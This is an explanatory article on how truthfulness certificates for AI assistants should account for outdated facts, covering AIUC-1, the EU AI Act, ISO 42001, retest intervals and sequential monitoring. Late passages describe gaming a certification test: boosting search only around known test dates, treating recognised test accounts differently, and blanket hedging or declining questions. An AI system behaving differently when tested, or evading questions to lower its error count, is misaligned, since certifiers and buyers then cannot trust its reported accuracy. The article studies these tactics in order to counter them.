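The closest thing to a truthfulness certificate is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) from a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, the certificate is valid for twelve months, and the holder must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

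The July 2026 edition of the standard confirms the three-month interval. Under requirement D002, companies must have outside experts evaluate hallucinated outputs at least that often. AIUC attached this edition to its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation.

That requirement doesn't make the experts check whether answers are current. A related requirement, D001, suggests safeguards such as fact-checking, citations and checks on the reliability of sources. An assistant that named Francis as pope in June 2025 and cited a reputable page from March could satisfy the last two. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists what the test report must contain, including the methods, the findings and the progress of any fixes. It doesn't mention the date of the facts or a maximum rate of hallucinations.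 A careful tester may well ask about recent events, but a buyer can't assume that the test covered them.

The EU's AI Act allows much longer periods. The European Commission's *Article 44* page gives a maximum of five years for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, and four years for a separate list of high-risk uses. Only the biometric systems on that list, such as face recognition, can need a certificate. Notified bodies, the organisations that assess these systems, issue the certificates and can renew them after a re-assessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline.

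The European Union's 2026 amendments to the Act skip from Article 43 to Article 50, leaving Article 44 unchanged. They postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says these rules will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it answers questions, so most assistants won't need an Article 44 certificate.

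Certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, runs on a three-year cycle. startiso's *Maintaining Compliance*, a lesson in an online course, describes surveillance audits in the first and second years. These audits examine the organisation's procedures, so a company could pass every one while its AI assistant's answers went out of date.

| Certificate | Maximum length | Checks in between | Explicit test of whether answers are current |
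| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIUC-1 | 12 months | technical tests at least every 3 months | no |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 4 or 5 years | provider's monitoring plan | not in Article 44 |
| ISO 42001 | 3 years | audits in years 1 and 2 | no, it covers management |

Even AIUC-1's three months would be too long for some systems. In the previous section's invented example, the system without updates starts at 2.0% and reaches 3.5% after three months, above its 3% threshold.

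### How laboratories set recalibration intervals

Laboratories have a similar problem with scales and thermometers, which drift after calibration. *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), from the international bodies for laboratory accreditation (ILAC) and legal metrology (OIML), covers how to choose the first interval and revise it later.

One method that ILAC and OIML describe is the "staircase", in which the laboratory lengthens the next interval if the instrument is comfortably within its permitted error at recalibration and shortens it if the error is too large. Another is the control chart, on which the laboratory plots successive results to see how fast the instrument drifts and how much its readings scatter.

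A certifier could apply the staircase to a falsehood rate. With a threshold of 3%, a result below 2.4% might lengthen the interval by half and a result above 3% might halve it. But a falsehood rate measured on 1,000 claims is noisy. A system with a true rate of 2.4% would score above 3% about 9% of the time, which would shorten its interval needlessly. A control chart is less sensitive to a single unlucky test because it uses the whole record.

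That record is usually short for an AI system, since developers replace a model within months, while a laboratory may keep the same balance for decades. Past changes to the answer key still apply to a new version, because they show how fast the facts change, which is the same for every system. Testers only have to remeasure the share of changes that each new version picks up.

A laboratory checks its instruments against a reference standard that barely changes, but a certifier tests an AI system against an answer key that itself needs updating. Instruments also often drift gradually, whereas a change of government can make forty answers false in a day. A retest interval based on past drift therefore needs a way to bring the next test forward.

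When a laboratory recalibrates an instrument and finds that it was out of tolerance, it has to consider which earlier measurements were affected. Likewise, when an AI system fails a retest, the certifier should tell buyers that the rate may have been too high at any time since the last test the system passed.

### What should the certificate state?

The certificate should give an as-of date, the date whose facts the certifier used to judge the answers. This should be the day of the test rather than the day of issue. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), an article by a manager at a firm that audits companies against the standard, certification typically takes four to eight weeks, and AIUC runs its technical tests before the full audit. The share of false claims from the system without updates rises by about half a percentage point per month, so a validity period that began on the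 day of issue would ignore the increase since the test.

A certificate should report separate error rates for evergreen and time-sensitive claims. Suppose a certifier checks 1,000 claims and finds ten false ones among 850 evergreen claims and ten among 150 time-sensitive claims. The overall error rate is 2.0%, but the separate rates are 1.2% and 6.7%. A buyer can reweight the separate rates to match a different mix of claims. For a news service in which 40% of the claims are time-sensitive, the overall rate would be 3.4%.

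The second rate is imprecise because it rests on only 150 claims. The certifier can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 11%. With 1,000 time-sensitive claims and the same share of false ones, that limit would be about 8%. It therefore makes sense to test more time-sensitive claims than their share of use suggests, then reduce their weight in the overall rate.

The certifier also needs a safety margin for changes that will happen before the certificate expires. The table shows the maximum number of false claims a system could make in a sample of 1,000 and still pass, given a 3% threshold at the end of the validity period and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a system. It uses the same mix of claims as the example in the previous section.

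| Validity period | No changes picked up | 90% picked up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day of the test only | 20 | 20 |
| 3 months | 8 | 19 |
| 12 months | cannot pass | 17 |

A system that picks up no changes can't earn a 12-month certificate, because even if it made no false claims on the day of the test, its false-claim rate would be about 4.5% a year later. For a system with good search, the same certificate lowers the number of false claims allowed on the test by only three. The table treats the share of changes picked up as known, but a cautious certifier would use the low end of the estimate.

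### When should it expire, and what should bring the next test forward?

The separate rates can have separate expiry dates. If supposedly evergreen facts have a hazard rate of 0.01 per year and the system picks up no changes, an evergreen rate of 1.2% takes almost two years to reach 3%. A rate for claims about prices or ministers may be valid for only weeks or months. When that rate expires, the evergreen rate can stay in force, much as a notified body can restrict a certificate instead of withdrawing it.

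A fixed expiry date ends a certificate without any decision by the certifier, which protects buyers if the certifier doesn't notice a change or would prefer not to act on it. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Its founders reply that false assurance would cost them money, because they would have to pay for losses on certified agents. Whichever incentive is stronger, a certifier that depends on its customers' fees has a reason to delay a suspension.

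Existing rules for early retests focus on changes to the system. AIUC-1 requires companies to name which changes need formal approval, such as a different model, a substantial change to the model's instructions, or a change that moves test results by 10% or more. The 10% threshold is far too coarse for a falsehood rate. If the test measures accuracy, a system could fall from 98% to 89% without reaching the threshold, while its false claims rose from 2% to 11%.

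In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposes a longer list of events that should trigger a reassessment, including new retrieval sources, a new group of customers and a drop in performance. The list does not include changes in facts outside the system. But AIUC's proposed definition of a material change would cover anything reasonably capable of altering an earlier conclusion about the system, and an election could do that.

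Elections, new tax years and major court rulings are obvious triggers for a new test. The certifier can label each entry in the answer key with what it depends on, such as a particular government or statute. If that government falls, the certifier updates the entries with that label and retests the system on only those questions. AIUC similarly prefers a targeted reassessment if the rest of the system is demonstrably unaffected.

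Asking those questions a day, a week and a month after the election would also show how long the system takes to update its answers. A random sample contains few recently changed facts, so it provides little evidence about this delay. The results of forty questions about a new government aren't independent, however, because an assistant that finds one list of the new ministers may answer them all correctly.

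Smaller changes can add up even when no single one seems important, so a certifier can count them. If it has set aside one percentage point for changes, that allows ten outdated claims out of 1,000. For a system that picks up no changes, the certifier should retest after ten of the answers that the system got right have changed. If a system picks up at least 76% of changes, the low end of the estimate in the previous section, the limit is about 42. Counting requires an up-to-date answer key but no new answers from the system.

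### Monitoring between tests

A certifier could check a few of the system's answers every week instead of waiting for an event to trigger a test. AIUC-1 already requires companies to keep logs of their systems' outputs where the law permits, and the certifier could sample answers from these logs. But frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a certifier ran a separate test each week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 93%.

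Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, designed a test that limits false alarms even when a model is checked repeatedly. The test first uses labelled examples to calculate an upper limit for the model's original error rate, then updates a lower limit for its current error rate as new labelled examples arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit is set low enough to hold at all times simultaneously, with a stated confidence, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level.

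A certifier can compare the lower limit with the certificate's threshold instead. For example, the certifier can imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the falsehood rate is above 3%. Each false claim doubles the gambler's money, and each true claim reduces it by about 3.1%. If the rate is exactly 3%, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, and by Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The certifier raises the alarm if the gambler reaches 20 dollars.

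If the true rate is 6% from the start, this takes about 275 claims on average. A rise to 4% is much harder to detect. The gambler above would slowly lose money at that rate, and even one who placed smaller bets suited to a 4% rate would need about 2,000 claims. At 50 claims a week, detection would take about six weeks in the first case and nine months in the second, so monitoring will catch a large failure but is a poor replacement for a safety margin.

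A long good record also delays the alarm. After 500 claims with ten false ones, the gambler has about 0.02 cents left and must win back all the lost money after the rate rises. *E-detectors* (2022), by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, avoids this by starting a new bet at every step and adding up the winnings. This makes the guarantee weaker, because it sets a minimum on the average time until a false alarm, but a false alarm will eventually happen.

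These methods all need fresh labels, so someone has to check the answers against current facts. If the answer key is out of date, outdated answers count as correct, and the gambler loses money on bets that should have doubled it.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) replaces the labels with the predictions of a second model trained to estimate the first one's errors. This can work when users start asking more of the questions that a system is bad at. It is much less promising when facts change. After a new pope takes office, the question and the system's answer may be the same as before, so an error model trained before the change would give the same estimate even though the answer is now wrong.

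### Should a certificate cover current facts at all?

Certifiers could avoid much of this work by covering only evergreen claims. The certified rate would stay valid longer, systems would be easier to compare, and a developer would not lose a certificate because of an event such as a minister's resignation. SimpleQA's question set is restricted in a similar way. One could also argue that certifiers should not vouch for answers that depend on future news and another company's search engine.

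The case for including current facts is that people rely on assistants for them. A buyer who sees a truthfulness certificate will probably assume that it covers the name of the current pope. Leaving such claims out would also give developers an incentive to switch search off. In the earlier comparison of search settings, the error rate on unchanged facts was 2.1% with search off and 3.0% when the system searched every time, but with search off the system got 38 of the 40 changed facts wrong instead of six.

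That seems a strong reason to test both. A short validity period and a safety margin answer most of the objection that nobody can vouch for tomorrow's news. A certificate that covers only evergreen facts is still reasonable for a product such as a chemistry tutor, as long as the title makes the restriction clear, because "Truthful" alone would imply that the certificate covers more than it does.

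### Cost, preparation and hedging

Frequent tests take a lot of time if a person has to check every claim. At five minutes each, 1,000 claims take about 83 hours, and four full tests a year take 333. If 150 of those claims are time-sensitive and the certifier checks only those in three of the four tests, the total falls to about 121 hours. Certifiers can also use one answer key for many systems, so developers can share the cost of keeping it current. A small company may still find this too expensive, in which case it is more honest to certify only the evergreen claims than to issue a full certificate and never retest the system.

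Developers might also prepare for a known test date. They could add recent facts to the system prompt or make the assistant search more often, then undo the changes to save money. These changes are harmless if they stay in place, since users benefit too. If a developer makes them for only one week in a 13-week quarter, a test on a random day would fall in that week about 8% of the time. AIUC-1 sets a maximum gap between tests, and that rule does not prevent an earlier, unannounced test. The certifier should use ordinary user accounts, because a developer could recognise a special test account and treat it differently.

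Sigman says AIUC helps companies fix gaps before it runs the technical tests. This makes sense if the aim is to get safeguards in place. To certify a falsehood rate, though, the certifier would also need to confirm later that the tested settings were still in use.

Retests could also encourage a developer to make its assistant hedge every answer or decline political questions for a month after an election. The earlier rule of counting dated replies as neither true nor false stops the developer from lowering its falsehood rate by adding dates, but the assistant could still become less useful. The certifier should report declined and dated replies separately for time-sensitive questions. If 4% of each system's answers are false, but one system answers 90 of 100 questions and the other answers 30, the first gives about 86 right answers and the second about 29.

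Date hedges on questions whose answers don't change are a useful warning sign, because an assistant that writes "as of March 2025, the chemical symbol for gold is Au" is probably adding dates to everything. The certifier can allow few such replies without discouraging a model without search from dating its answer about who is pope.
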